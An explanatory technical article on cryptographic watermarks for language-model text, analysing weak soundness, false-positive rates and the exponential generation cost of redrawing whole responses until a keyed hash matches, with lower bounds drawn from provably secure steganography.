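# Weak soundness in cryptographic watermarking and its cost in generation time

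## What a watermark detector guarantees

A text watermark is a hidden signal that the operator of a language model plants in the model's output during generation. Anyone with the operator's secret key can run a detector on a passage to find out whether it came from the marked model. To readers without the key, the text looks like ordinary prose. Google already uses a watermark called SynthID-Text commercially in Gemini, according to *TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues, 2026), which describes a watermark built at Meta. Researchers in cryptographic watermarking try to prove guarantees about such schemes, ideally for every text and against every adversary with realistic computing power.

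A detector can miss marked text or flag unmarked text. Researchers mostly consider false flags the worse error. In *Multi-use LLM Watermarking and the False Detection Problem*, Fu and Russell (2025) point to students accused of cheating and users who lose their accounts. In *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models*, Christ, Gunn and Zamir (2023) hold that false accusations should be "completely unacceptable".

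Soundness is the guarantee that false flags practically never happen. Weak soundness limits their probability to at most 2^-b, for some b that the operator picks. In the scheme for which Christ and colleagues introduced the term, raising b by one halves this bound but doubles the expected number of complete responses that the model must draw before it can deliver one. Whether this increase is unavoidable, or another method could require less, depends on exactly what is guaranteed.

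### Models, keys and detectors

A language model can be treated here as a deterministic function that takes a prompt and the tokens written so far and returns a probability for every possible next token. (Tokens are words or pieces of words; "watermarking" might split into "water", "mark" and "ing".) Software samples one token from those probabilities, appends it, calls the model again, and stops when it draws a special end token. All the randomness enters at the sampling step, which is where a watermark can be hidden.

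Christ and colleagues define a watermarking scheme as three algorithms:

- Setup takes the security parameter λ, a number that fixes the length of the key and the strength of the cryptography, and outputs a random secret key k.
- Generate takes k and a prompt, and outputs a marked response.
- Detect takes k and a text, and outputs true or false.

Detect receives neither the prompt nor the model's probabilities. This makes detection harder but reflects real use, since a teacher checking an essay does not know what the student typed into the chatbot.

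### Soundness, strong and weak

A scheme is sound if, for every text x of reasonable length (at most polynomial in λ),

Pr[ Detect(k, x) = true ] ≤ negl(λ), where Setup draws k at random.

Here negl(λ) stands for a negligible quantity, one that shrinks faster than one over any polynomial in λ. So 2^-λ is negligible and 1/λ³ is not. Weak soundness keeps the left-hand side and puts a stated bound on the right:

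Pr[ Detect(k, x) = true ] ≤ ε = 2^-b.

Christ and colleagues use "weak soundness" for a false-positive rate ε of one over a polynomial. At that rate, anyone who tests polynomially many texts should expect some false flags, whereas at a negligible rate, any efficient process is very unlikely to encounter one.

The simplest detector that fits the definition computes a keyed hash of the text, a string of b bits, and flags the text if all b bits are zero. Suppose first that the hash is a random oracle, an ideal random function that every party can query. It assigns each new text b independent, uniformly random bits and returns the same bits if that text is queried again. The detector therefore flags each text with probability exactly 2^-b.

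Nobody can build such a ledger, because the generator and the detector would have to agree in advance on an entry for every possible text. They use a pseudorandom function F(k, x) instead. A computer can evaluate F quickly from a short key k, the same input always gives the same output, and no efficient algorithm without the key can distinguish F's outputs from the ledger's entries. The soundness bound becomes 2^-b plus a negligible term. If F mapped some text x to all zeros noticeably more often than 2^-b, an observer could distinguish F from the ledger by querying x, which would contradict the definition of a pseudorandom function.

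Proofs often assume a random oracle, and the software uses a standard hash function in its place. This idealisation is widely accepted, but a real hash function is not a random oracle. *ChainMark* (2026) uses SHA-256 in place of the oracle, and *Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models* (2023) also models its hash function as a random oracle.

Loosening the soundness requirement can make a watermark only so robust to editing. *The Coding Limits of Robust Watermarking for Generative Models* (Francati, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) considers detectors that may flag a constant fraction c of random strings. It proves that if an adversary can corrupt more than half the bits of a binary signal, by any fixed margin, such a detector must fail on close to a fraction 1 − c of the tampered signals. With c at one half, the detector flags half of random strings and still fails on about half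 of tampered signals.

### Completeness, entropy and undetectability

A detector that always returns "false" is perfectly sound. Completeness rules it out by requiring the detector to recognise marked text, but this requirement can only apply when the model could have written something different. For example, a good model has essentially one answer when asked for the capital of France, so that answer cannot carry a mark.

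The condition uses empirical entropy, the amount of chance that went into one particular response:

H(x) = −log2 Pr[ the model answers the prompt with x ].

Because the probabilities of successive tokens multiply, their entropies add. A token to which the model gave probability 1/2 contributes one bit, a token at 1/8 contributes three, and a near-certain token contributes next to nothing. *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* (2024) describes the total as the number of random bits it took to draw the text. A scheme is then complete with entropy threshold t(L) if, for a response x of length L that Generate produced,

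Pr[ Detect(k, x) = false and H(x) ≥ t(L) ] ≤ negl(λ).

Christ and colleagues show why entropy should be measured for the single response rather than averaged over the model's responses, using a counterexample similar to this one. A model that returns an empty response 99% of the time and a random string of 100,000 bits otherwise has an average entropy of over 1,000 bits, but each empty response carries only about 0.014 bits. A sound scheme cannot flag the empty response, and a scheme that leaves the model's behaviour visibly unchanged must keep producing it.

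That last requirement is undetectability. Let D be any efficient algorithm that sends prompts of its choice, picks each one in the light of earlier answers, and finally outputs 0 or 1. D may also query the original model's token probabilities; only the key is secret. The scheme is undetectable if, for every such D,

| Pr[ D outputs 1 when the original model answers ] − Pr[ D outputs 1 when Generate answers ] | ≤ negl(λ).

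A user who noticed worse writing from the marked model would be such a D, so undetectability implies that quality does not suffer.

Undetectability also requires a higher entropy threshold. At most 2^t responses to a given prompt can have empirical entropy of t bits or less. If the scheme marks a noticeable share of those, an observer can detect the watermark by sampling until the frequency of each response is clear and comparing the frequencies with the original model's. Christ and colleagues show that a number of queries exponential in t is enough. Undetectability can hold only against observers with bounded computing time, because an unbounded observer could take polynomially many samples, search through every possible key, and expose any sound scheme whose marks appear at all regularly.

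Later papers still use these definitions. *Improved Pseudorandom Codes from Permuted Puzzles* (2025) keeps the same notions of empirical entropy, undetectability and soundness, and *Can we Watermark Low-Entropy LLM Outputs?* (2026) also states soundness for any fixed text.

### What the 2^-b is a probability of

In the definition, the text is fixed before the key is drawn at random. *Global Sketch-Based Watermarking for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) calls this "key-randomized" soundness. An operator, however, draws a key once and then uses it on many texts. With the key fixed, a deterministic detector always gives the same result for the same text. If an honest student's essay is the unlucky one in 1,024, rerunning the test on appeal will flag it again. A new key would give the essay another chance to pass, but an operator who wants to recognise last year's output has to keep testing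 last year's key as well.

Because weak soundness averages over keys, it also allows a detector to fail completely under a small fraction of them. For example, suppose a detector flags every text when the first b bits of the key are zero and makes no errors otherwise. It fails for one key in 2^b, yet it satisfies weak soundness at 2^-b. The definition bounds the average number of false flags, which guarantees only that at most one key in ten produces ten or more times the bound. The hash detector is much more consistent across keys, because under a random oracle different texts get independent draws and the number of false flags stays close to its average.

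Real detectors fall between these two. Many of them report a p-value, the probability that unmarked text would score at least as high as the text under test, and flag a text when the p-value is at most 2^-b. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (Fernandez, Sander and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a key that secretly colours half the vocabulary green at each step. If 65 of 100 tokens are green, the p-value is 0.0018 by the exact binomial formula, or about 2^-9. This calculation is right on average over keys. But a fixed key favours particular short word sequences, and if those are common in English, the green share of ordinary text rises from 0.5 to, say, 0.505.

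A green share of 0.505 would go unnoticed in an unmarked text of 700 tokens. In an unmarked text of 100,000 tokens, it lies more than three standard deviations above the expected value, and a detector set at b = 10 would flag about half of all such texts. Fernandez and colleagues therefore tried 50 candidate keys for each configuration, kept the one whose p-values on unmarked text looked most uniform, and checked the resulting rates on 1.5 million Wikipedia documents. This is a sensible precaution, but the collection is too small to check settings beyond around b = 20, where one expects between one and two false flags in total, so the operator has to trust the mathematics for anything stronger.

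The definition also requires that the text not depend on the key. Someone who knows the key can search for a version of a text that the detector flags. If an essay has ten places where either of two synonyms would do, it has 1,024 possible versions, and at b = 10 the hash detector should flag about one of them. Someone with access to the detector can run the same search without the key, and *ChainMark* explicitly excludes such an adversary from its model. Protection against deliberate fakes is a separate property, unforgeability, which digital signatures can provide.

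Copying breaks independence too. If a journalist quotes a marked paragraph, the detector may flag the article even though the journalist wrote the rest without the model. Less obviously, the same problem arises when a second model is trained on marked output. Sander and colleagues found that their watermark carries over to such a model, so text that the first operator never generated can still set off the detector. They consider this useful because it exposes unauthorised copying of a model, but the 2^-b bound does not apply to that text.

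### How far to trust a flag

If a detector's false-positive rate equals the bound, it flags on average about 977 of a million unmarked essays at b = 10 and about one at b = 20.

Whether 977 is tolerable depends on how many texts are marked. Suppose that 1,000 of 100,000 texts are marked and the detector catches all of them. At b = 7, it also flags about 773 of the 99,000 unmarked texts, so only about 56% of flags are correct, which is too low to justify expelling anyone. At b = 10, the false flags fall to about 97, and 91% of flags are correct. At b = 20, more than 99.99% are correct.

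Odds make the arithmetic easier:

odds that a flagged text is marked = (marked share ÷ unmarked share) × detection rate × 2^b.

Each additional bit doubles the odds that a flagged text is marked. If one text in a hundred is marked, it takes about 6.6 bits for a flag to be as likely right as wrong. If one in a thousand is marked, it takes about ten. A detector that catches only half the marked texts loses exactly one bit, so at b = 10 with one marked text in a hundred, its flags are right 84% of the time instead of 91%. Since 2^-b is an upper bound on the false-positive rate, a real detector may do better than these figures.

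### Several tests on one text

So far one text has met one test. Often a detector runs many, and flags the text if any of them succeeds. The chance that at least one of m events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances (the union bound), so m tests at 2^-b each give a false-positive probability of at most

m × 2^-b = 2^-(b − log2 m).

Running m tests weakens the guarantee by up to log2(m) bits. The loss is smaller when the tests overlap heavily, because they then tend to fail together. The bound holds whether or not the tests are independent.

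Searching many keys or passages can greatly weaken a detector's guarantee. An operator might give every user a separate key to trace a text to the account that produced it. *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (Cohen, Hoover and Schoenbach, 2024) cites a figure of 180 million monthly ChatGPT users. Searching that many keys can remove up to 27.4 bits from the guarantee, so a detector with b = 20 per key would have no guarantee left. Searching for a marked passage anywhere in a 1,000-token document means checking about half a million possible passages, which can remove up to 19 bits.

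Fu and Russell study the case with many users. Existing designs compared the highest score over all user identities with a threshold, so false flags increased with the number of users. Fu and Russell instead reserve some of the tokens for a single mark that means only "this is machine text", and use the other tokens for the identity. Whether to accuse anyone then depends on one test again, but that test is based on fewer tokens.

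Tokens can in fact pay for extra tests quite directly. *Watermarking Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (2025) describes a detector that tries m possible seeds, and flags a text of L tokens if the average score per token exceeds 1 + ζ under any of them. Unmarked text averages 1. The false-positive probability is at most

m × exp( −L (ζ − ln(1 + ζ)) ).

With ζ = 0.5, each token contributes about 0.136 bits to the guarantee. A detector with one seed reaches b = 20 at 147 tokens. With 1,024 seeds, it needs ten more bits to reach the same b, which brings the total to 220 tokens.

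### What a bit can cost

Schemes differ in who pays for a larger b, and there are three costs on which to compare them.

The operator supplies the model computation for every query. The natural measure of this computation is how much the model has to generate for each response it delivers. The overhead ranges from a doubling with every bit to the increase of at most 0.3% in sampling time that Sander and colleagues report for their watermark.

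Requiring long or high-entropy text reduces coverage, because the operator gives up on marking or recognising short and predictable responses. The detector in *LLM Watermarking Using Mixtures and Statistical-to-Computational Gaps* (Abdalla and Vershynin, 2025) also relies on secret colourings of the vocabulary. It flags a text of N tokens when the share of green tokens exceeds the share of red ones by at least √(2 ln(1/ε)/N). With ε = 2^−b and N = 1,000, that means 559 green tokens at b = 10 and 584 at b = 20. For the same proportion of green, doubling b requires a text twice as long, so each additional bit adds a fixed number of tokens rather than doubling the requirement. The model must also have some choice of tokens, because when it is nearly certain of the next word, the colouring can hardly change the outcome and the token adds almost no evidence.

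Whoever checks the text has to run the detector, which usually takes little computation. *ChainMark*, for example, needs a number of hash computations proportional to the length of the text, and no access to the model. Detection takes more computation when it has to provide more information or involves more tests. Sander and colleagues weight each token by an estimate of its entropy, so the detector has to run a smaller language model over the text once. If each of n users has a separate key, detection takes n checks, which Cohen and colleagues consider too slow for widespread use. Their construction encodes the user's identity bit by bit, with a pair of keys for each bit, and reduces detection time to the order of log n.

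## Redrawing whole responses until a hash matches

A detector can easily check whether a response's keyed hash is b zeros, but generating fluent text with that hash is harder. Because the hash looks random, a half-finished response can't be used to predict the final hash. The obvious solution is to finish the response, compute its hash, and start again if it isn't all zeros.

Christ and colleagues turn this idea into a scheme that is undetectable and weakly sound. They present it as a warm-up for a faster scheme that marks one token at a time, and the conference version of their paper mentions it only in passing. The scheme's proofs are short and show exactly how each bit increases generation time.

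### The procedure

To answer a prompt with key k, Generate takes these steps:

1. Draw a complete response x from the model.
2. Compute its empirical entropy H(x). If H(x) ≤ 6λ, return x unmarked.
3. Otherwise, check whether F(k, x) is b zeros and H(x) > 6λ. As long as either condition fails, replace x with a new draw for the same prompt and check again.
4. Return x.

Detect only checks whether F(k, x) is b zeros. It doesn't use the entropy, which it could not compute without the prompt. Generate can compute the entropy with almost no extra computation, because it already has the probability of every token it sampled.

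Suppose b = 2 and a prompt asks for a bedtime story. The first draw is a long story with hash 10, so the generator discards it. The second is a one-line refusal, which the generator discards whatever its hash because its entropy is too low. The third is another long story, and its hash is 00, so the user receives it.

The generator returns a refusal if it is the first draw, but discards any refusal drawn later in the loop. The first draw already decides, with the model's own probabilities, whether the user gets a high-entropy or a low-entropy response. If the loop could also end in a refusal, refusals would appear more often than in the original model, and an observer who saw enough responses could notice.

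### Weak soundness and completeness

The earlier argument still applies because Detect is the simple hash test, whose soundness bound of 2^-b plus a negligible term does not depend on the model.

Completeness is just as direct. A response with more than 6λ bits of entropy can leave the generator only by passing the check in step 3, so its hash is b zeros. The detector evaluates the same function with the same key on the same text and gets the same zeros. It therefore never misses such a response. (A response with exactly 6λ bits goes out unmarked, which the definition strictly forbids at a threshold of 6λ. Replacing > with ≥ in the algorithm repairs this.)

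The guarantee covers only the complete, unaltered response. If the user deletes a comma or quotes only half of the response, the hash takes a new value, and the detector flags the resulting text with probability 2^-b, the same as for unrelated text.

The threshold is also fairly high. With λ = 128, a common key length, it is 768 bits, so a 500-token response qualifies only if its tokens average more than 1.54 bits each. Christ and colleagues measured the responses of popular models and found that empirical entropy grows roughly in proportion to length, so in practice a response has enough entropy if it is long enough. This threshold has the advantage of staying fixed as the text grows, while that of their main scheme rises with the square root of the length.

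### Why the redrawing leaves no trace

An observer can notice that responses are being selected by their hash if the model has low entropy. Suppose a model answers "heads" or "tails" with equal probability, and an operator runs the loop with b = 1 and no entropy test. The random oracle assigns each word a fixed bit. For half of all oracles, exactly one of the words passes, and the user sees that word every time. For another quarter, neither word passes, and the loop never ends.

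Both failures occur because the generator hashes the same text twice and gets the same result. The proof of undetectability shows that this almost never happens when responses have enough entropy. Assume for now that every possible response to every prompt has an empirical entropy of at least 5λ, meaning the model produces each one with probability at most 2^-5λ (a min-entropy of at least 5λ). Assume also that b ≤ λ.

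Let an observer send as many as 2^λ prompts, far more than any efficient algorithm could. The generator makes 2^b draws per prompt on average, hence at most 2^λ × 2^λ = 2^2λ in total. That many draws form fewer than 2^4λ pairs, and the two texts in a pair coincide with probability at most 2^-5λ. By the union bound, the probability that any text occurs twice is at most

2^4λ × 2^-5λ = 2^-λ,

which is negligible. (The total number of draws can exceed its average. Allowing for an excess by a factor of 2^(λ/4) weakens the bound but leaves it negligible.)

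If no text occurs twice, each hash value is a fresh string of b random bits, independent of the text. The generator keeps a draft when all b bits are zero, so every draft has the same probability of being kept, 2^-b. The response it keeps therefore has exactly the same distribution as an ordinary draw.

The remaining step removes the assumption about the model. Let p be the probability that a draw for the given prompt has more than 6λ bits of entropy. If p is at most 2^-λ, an efficient observer will almost certainly never receive such a response, and the generator returns all others unaltered. If p is larger, consider the high-entropy responses alone. Each has probability below 2^-6λ in the original model, and restricting attention to this group divides that by p, which gives

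Pr[ x | high entropy ] < 2^-6λ ÷ 2^-λ = 2^-5λ.

The previous argument needed this min-entropy, which is why the threshold is 6λ. One λ covers the case of a small p, and the other five cover the number of pairs.

The same count appears in older work on steganography, the hiding of messages in innocent-looking communication. Dedić, Itkis and colleagues (2008), in *Upper and Lower Bounds on Black-Box Steganography*, analyse a sender who draws documents until a keyed function of the document equals the next few bits of the secret message. A watermark in effect sends the message "b zeros" every time. For q documents with min-entropy h, they bound an observer's advantage by approximately

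q² × 2^(2b − h),

which is the square of the total number of draws, q × 2^b, divided by 2^h.

At b = 10 and a min-entropy of 100 bits, the formula gives an observer who collects a million responses (about 2^20) an advantage of at most around 2^-40. An operator who worries only about observers who collect that many responses could set the threshold far below the asymptotic 768 bits and mark many more responses.

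Dedić and colleagues also describe a variant whose security does not depend on the entropy of the documents. Sender and receiver keep a shared count of the documents sent so far. This suits two correspondents, but a watermark detector that receives a single essay has no record of its number. It would have to try every possible number, and m tries can weaken the soundness guarantee by up to log2(m) bits.

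### The expected number of draws

Theorem 3 of the paper puts the cost at 1 + 2^b draws per response on average. To derive this, treat the first draw purely as a way of deciding whether the response should have high entropy, and discard it if so. Each later draw succeeds if it has high entropy (probability p) and its hash is b zeros (probability 2^-b). The generator therefore needs 2^b/p later draws on average, but it enters the loop only with probability p:

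expected draws = 1 + p × (1/p) × 2^b = 1 + 2^b.

Algorithm 1, as printed, does slightly better, because it does not discard the first draw. If that draw already has high entropy and a hash of b zeros, the loop ends before it begins. The generator makes later draws only if the first has high entropy and fails the hash test, which has probability p × (1 − 2^-b). So, whenever high-entropy responses can occur,

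expected draws = 1 + p × (1 − 2^-b) × 2^b/p = 1 + 2^b − 1 = 2^b.

If they cannot occur, the process takes one draw. The difference of one matters little at b = 10, but at b = 1 the two counts are two draws and three.

The average number of draws does not depend on p, so a prompt that almost always gets a short answer takes as many draws on average as a prompt for an epic poem. However, the draws are spread very unevenly across users. With p = 0.01 and b = 10, 99 users in a hundred receive an answer after one draw, and the other user waits for about 102,000.

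The derivation also treats every hash value as fresh, but this can fail. Suppose a model has only one high-entropy response to some prompt, with probability 2^-7λ. If the first draw is that response and its hash is wrong, no later draw can pass, and the generator runs forever. The expected number of draws for this prompt is therefore infinite. The event is too rare to matter in practice, but Theorem 3 as stated does not exclude it.

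### Why b has to stay logarithmic

With a random oracle, the proof of undetectability works for any b up to λ. Replacing the oracle with a pseudorandom function lowers this limit considerably, because such a function is guaranteed to look random only to observers that run in time polynomial in λ.

The usual proof would start by assuming that an observer D can distinguish the marked model from the original when the generator uses F. It would then build a tester with access to an unknown function, either F or a random oracle. The tester runs D and answers each of D's prompts by running the redrawing loop with the unknown function. D has practically no advantage with a random oracle, as the count of pairs shows. If D does noticeably better with F, the tester has distinguished F from a random oracle, which contradicts the definition.

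The contradiction requires an efficient tester, and this one does all the redrawing itself, at about 2^b draws per prompt. So 2^b can be at most polynomial in λ, which limits b to O(log λ). The false-positive rate 2^-b is then at least one over a polynomial, which is why Christ and colleagues can claim only weak soundness for the scheme.

The O(log λ) bound limits how fast b can grow with λ, but it doesn't set a maximum b for any particular λ. At λ = 128, for example, 2^b equals λ when b = 7, λ² when b = 14, and λ³ when b = 21. A negligible false-positive rate would require b to grow faster than log λ, which the bound rules out.

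The proof could cover larger b if we assumed a stronger function, one that looks random even to observers who run for 2^b steps. Cryptographers often make such assumptions. But this would not help the operator much, because the generator would still have to make 2^b draws, so generation time would still limit b. The soundness bound does not require this limit, because testing a fixed text takes only one evaluation of F.

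### Expected time is not worst-case time

Even with a small b, the generator is efficient only on average, and no number of draws guarantees that it will finish. This matters to cryptographers because the standard class of adversaries consists of algorithms with a strict polynomial time limit, as Katz and Lindell (2005) explain in *Handling Expected Polynomial-Time Strategies in Simulation-Based Security Proofs*. Expected polynomial time brings conceptual and technical difficulties.

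A program that is efficient on average can become inefficient when it forms part of a larger one. Klooß gives a small example in *On expected polynomial runtime in cryptography*. A program that takes 2^λ steps with probability 2^-λ, and no steps otherwise, takes one step on average. If a later process takes the square of the program's running time, that process takes 2^λ steps on average.

The redrawing scheme can behave this way. For a prompt with p = 2^-λ, the generator enters the loop with probability 2^-λ and then needs about 2^(λ+b) draws. The mean number of draws is still 2^b, but the mean of its square is around 2^(λ+2b+1), which is exponential in λ.

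The proof above also has a gap, because the tester runs in expected polynomial time, while the definition of a pseudorandom function covers only testers with a strict time limit. A lemma in Klooß fills this gap. Suppose a tester runs in expected polynomial time with the random oracle, and distinguishes F from the oracle with some noticeable advantage δ. We stop it after 4/δ times its expected number of steps with the oracle. By Markov's inequality, it reaches this limit with probability at most δ/4 when it has the oracle. If it reaches the limit much more often with F, then the running time alone distinguishes the two functions. Otherwise, stopping early barely changes its outputs, so its outputs with F still differ from those with the oracle. In both cases, a tester with a strict limit retains an advantage of at least δ/4.

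The lemma suits this scheme well because it requires a bound on the loop's running time with only one of the two functions, and that function need not be F. It also covers running times that no efficient test can distinguish from expected polynomial ones, which should handle the endless loop in the corner case.

### What it costs for 500 tokens

Suppose every response has 500 tokens and enough entropy to receive a mark. The number of draws then follows a geometric distribution with success probability 2^-b. The mean is 2^b draws, and 99% of responses need at most about 4.6 times that many.

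| b | Mean draws | Mean tokens | 99th percentile of draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1,000 | 7 |
| 5 | 32 | 16,000 | 146 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 512,000 | 4,714 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 524 million | 4.8 million |

At 100 tokens per second, an ordinary response takes five seconds. With b = 10 and responses drawn one at a time, the average rises to 85 minutes, and one response in a hundred takes more than six and a half hours. With b = 20, the average is 61 days.

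The scheme is useless for a commercial chatbot at any b large enough to protect students from false accusations. Even b = 5 multiplies the computation by 32 and still falsely flags 3% of unmarked essays.

### Stopping early

An operator can impose a limit of T draws and return the last one even if its hash is wrong. This gives the generator a firm time limit. The detector is unchanged, so weak soundness is unaffected. If every response has high entropy, undetectability survives as well, since the hash is unrelated to the text. Only completeness suffers. A response goes out unmarked if all T draws fail, which has probability

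(1 − 2^-b)^T.

At b = 10, a limit of 1,024 draws leaves 37% of responses unmarked. A limit of 4,714 leaves 1% unmarked, and a limit of about 90,800 reduces the fraction to 2^-128.

If some responses to a prompt have low entropy, the last of the T draws may be one of them, and returning it would make low-entropy responses too common. The generator should instead return the most recent high-entropy draw, which always exists because the loop starts only after a high-entropy first draw. Failures also become more frequent, because many of the T draws produce low-entropy text. They make up the largest share of all responses when p, the probability of a high-entropy response, is about 2^b/T. About 37% of high-entropy responses then go out unmarked. With b = 10 and T = 4,714, this value of p is about 22%.

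Failures make up about 2^b/(2.7 × T) of all responses to such a prompt. This share falls only in proportion to 1/T, so no polynomial limit makes it negligible for every prompt. The scheme therefore cannot give the operator both a strict time limit and full completeness.

Does stopping early at least make the evidence cheaper? It does not. Take again the case where all responses have high entropy, and let d be the share of marked-model responses that the detector catches, so d = 1 − (1 − 2^-b)^T. The average number of draws under the limit is

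2^b × (1 − (1 − 2^-b)^T) = d × 2^b.

By the odds formula, a flag raises the odds that a text is marked by a factor of d × 2^b, which is also the mean number of draws. For example, with b = 10 and a limit of 710 draws, generation takes 512 draws on average and the detector catches half of all responses. Setting b = 9 with no limit takes the same average number of draws and makes flags just as reliable, but the detector catches every response.

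The same equality holds for a version that redraws less often. In *Reconciling Privacy with Provenance for Language Model Watermarks*, Han and Hashimoto (2026) want to estimate what share of a large collection of texts a model wrote, while revealing little about any single text. Their keyed hash colours half of all complete responses green and half red. The generator returns a green response at once. It returns a red one with a probability that depends on the privacy setting, for instance 37%, and otherwise draws again, up to 20 draws.

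At that setting the generator accepts a draw with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.37 ≈ 0.68, so it needs about 1.46 draws on average. Han and Hashimoto measured around 1.5 in experiments on web text, essays and code. About 73% of the responses are green instead of 50%, so finding that a text is green raises the odds that it came from the generator by a factor of 0.73/0.5 = 1.46. The method needs few extra draws because a green result is hardly any evidence, as they intended. Generation almost never reaches their limit of 20 draws, whereas at b = 10 the same limit would leave 98% of responses unmarked.

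Dedić and colleagues prove a lower bound that bears on whether a cleverer way of choosing among whole responses could improve on this trade-off.

### Parallel draws and response time

An operator with enough hardware can make many draws at once. Starting 1,024 draws together at b = 10 gives a 63% chance that at least one passes. If the operator repeats such batches until a draw passes, the average wait falls from 85 minutes to about eight seconds.

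Drawing responses in parallel batches raises the total computation from 1,024 draws to about 1,620, because the generator finishes a whole batch even when an early response in it has already matched. Han and Hashimoto consider a parallel version of their own scheme and call it "highly wasteful".

If the generator draws responses in parallel and returns whichever passing one finishes first, it will favour short responses, and its output will no longer match the original model's distribution. To avoid this, it has to number the draws in advance and return the passing response with the lowest number, even if that means waiting for a slower draw.

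The definition of undetectability assumes that an observer sends prompts and sees only the text that comes back, but a real user can also time the responses. A model that takes five seconds for a short factual answer and an hour and a half for an essay is easy to tell from one that takes seconds for both, even if their texts match perfectly.

A user can also tell from the generation time which responses carry a mark. At b = 10, a high-entropy response has a 1 in 1,024 chance of passing on the first draw, so an answer that arrives at normal speed is very probably unmarked. A student could then paraphrase only the slow answers.

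The operator could hide this by holding back every response until a fixed deadline. At b = 10 with sequential draws, the deadline would have to be six and a half hours for 99% of marked responses to meet it, and even a user who asked for the capital of France would have to wait that long. The service also can't display text as the model writes it, as chatbots usually do, because it can't check a response's hash until the last token has been drawn.

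## Why whole-response sampling cannot be cheaper

At b = 10, the redrawing loop discards an average of 1,023 finished responses for each one it delivers. A short proof shows that no other rule for choosing among whole responses can lower this average.

### A bound from soundness

Suppose a generator draws complete responses from the model, independently of one another and of the key, and returns one of them unaltered. It can use any rule to choose the response, and the detector can be any that satisfies weak soundness.

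Since the draws do not depend on the key, the detector flags each one with probability at most 2^-b. By the union bound, the probability that T draws include a text the detector would flag is at most T × 2^-b. With b = 10 and 100 draws, for example, at least 90% of responses must be unmarked.

A generator may also decide as it goes along when to stop. To cover this case, fix a key k and let q_k be the share of the model's responses that the detector flags under k. Wald's identity states that the expected number of flagged draws is q_k times the expected number of draws, provided that the generator cannot look ahead before it decides to stop. A generator that always returns a flagged text must draw at least one, so

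E[ draws | k ] ≥ 1/q_k.

Soundness limits only the average of q_k over keys. But by Jensen's inequality, the average of the reciprocals is at least the reciprocal of the average, and therefore

E[ draws ] ≥ E[ 1/q_k ] ≥ 1/E[ q_k ] ≥ 2^b.

Differences in q_k between keys only increase the average number of draws. For example, if q_k is 1.5 × 2^-10 for half the keys and 0.5 × 2^-10 for the others, the detector still satisfies soundness at b = 10, but the generator needs at least 1,365 draws on average.

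The hash scheme makes 2^b draws on average when every response has high entropy, so it meets the bound exactly. When only a share p of responses have high entropy, it marks only that share but still makes 2^b draws on average, which is also optimal. Draws that have high entropy and that the detector would flag make up at most p × 2^-b of all draws, averaged over keys. If p is not negligible, undetectability and completeness together require the generator to return such a text with probability very close to p. It therefore needs at least about p ÷ (p × 2^-b) = 2^b draws.

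The argument also covers generators that mark only some of their responses. For a key with q_k = 2^-b, the detector can catch a share d of responses only if the generator makes at least d × 2^b draws on average. Stopping the redrawing loop early meets this minimum exactly. The method of Han and Hashimoto also meets it, and becomes the redrawing loop if only a share 2^-b of responses are green and the generator never returns a red one.

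The generator can average fewer than d × 2^b draws because soundness averages over keys. Suppose half of all keys never flag anything and the other half flag texts with probability 2^-9. This satisfies soundness at b = 10. The detector catches half of all responses, so the formula gives 512 draws. But the generator makes one draw under a key that never flags and 512 under a key that does, for an average of about 256. An operator, however, draws only one key, and gets either no watermark or twice the advertised false-positive rate.

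*Distortion-Free Semantic Watermarks for Black-Box Generative Models* (2026) proves a version of the bound for images, showing that choosing one of N unmodified outputs can raise the detection rate to at most N times the false-positive rate. Its watermark is weaker on single images than methods that write a signal into the generation process, but much stronger when the detector adds up scores over several images. The union bound allows this because two draws for each of ten images give 2^10 ways to choose the set, so 20 draws can provide up to ten bits of evidence about the whole set. Each image on its own provides at most one bit, and a teacher usually has only one essay to test, so cannot add up scores in this way.

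### Hiding messages by rejection sampling

Cryptographers had already encountered this exponential running time in steganography. *Provably Secure Steganography* (Hopper, Langford and von Ahn, 2002) considers two prisoners, Alice and Bob, who want to plan an escape in letters that a warden reads. Encrypted letters would give them away, so Alice has to hide her message in letters that look like her usual ones.

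Hopper and colleagues model Alice's usual letters as a channel, a probability distribution over the next document given everything she has sent so far. Alice can draw from the channel as often as she likes, but she does not know the probabilities. They don't assume she knows them because the source might be a person, or a video camera pointed at a complicated scene.

To hide one bit, Alice draws documents until a keyed function of the document and a shared counter equals that bit. If none matches after as many draws as the key has bits, she sends the last one anyway. Bob evaluates the same function to read the bit, and an error-correcting code corrects the resulting errors.

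The original proof was wrong, as Dedić and colleagues recount. It was meant to show that, with a truly random function, Alice's documents follow the channel's distribution exactly. But if the channel has three documents with probabilities of 40%, 30% and 30%, Alice sends the most common one only about 37% of the time, because if its hash is wrong, it stays wrong however often she draws it. A warden who observed enough documents would notice the difference.

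In the journal version (2009), Hopper, von Ahn and Langford repair this by allowing Alice only two draws each time she sends a bit. If the first document has the wrong hash, she sends the second regardless of its hash. Every document then keeps its usual probability, but it carries the right bit only about three times in four. Alice therefore sends each bit many times, and Bob takes a majority vote. They also give a sampler that hides w bits at once and needs about 2^w draws.

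### How much a sender can hide

Can Alice do better than 2^w? Dedić and colleagues presented a proof in 2005 that she can save at most a constant factor, and published the journal version in 2009. Their theorem concerns a random message of l × w bits, which Alice spreads over l documents. Let ρ be the probability that Bob misreads the message, and δ the warden's advantage in telling Alice's documents from ordinary ones. For any system in which Alice can only sample, there is a channel on which she needs at least

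(2^w / e) × (1/2 − ρ − R × δ)

draws per document on average. Here e is about 2.718, and R is close to 1 if the channel uses only a small part of all possible documents. With perfect secrecy and no errors, this comes to 2^w/5.4. At w = 10, Alice needs at least 188 draws per document, compared with about 1,024 for the rejection sampler.

The proof begins by counting. Imagine that the channel has written down an endless list of draws for each of the l positions. To send the fifth draw in some position, Alice has to make five draws there. The number of ways to pick one draw per position with a total cost of at most N is the binomial coefficient "N choose l". Each pick decodes to a single message, so at most that many of the 2^(lw) messages are affordable. As a share of all messages, this is less than

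(N × e / (l × 2^w))^l.

For ten documents with ten bits each, 1,000 draws cover fewer than two messages in a million. This holds for any decoder, however much computation it uses.

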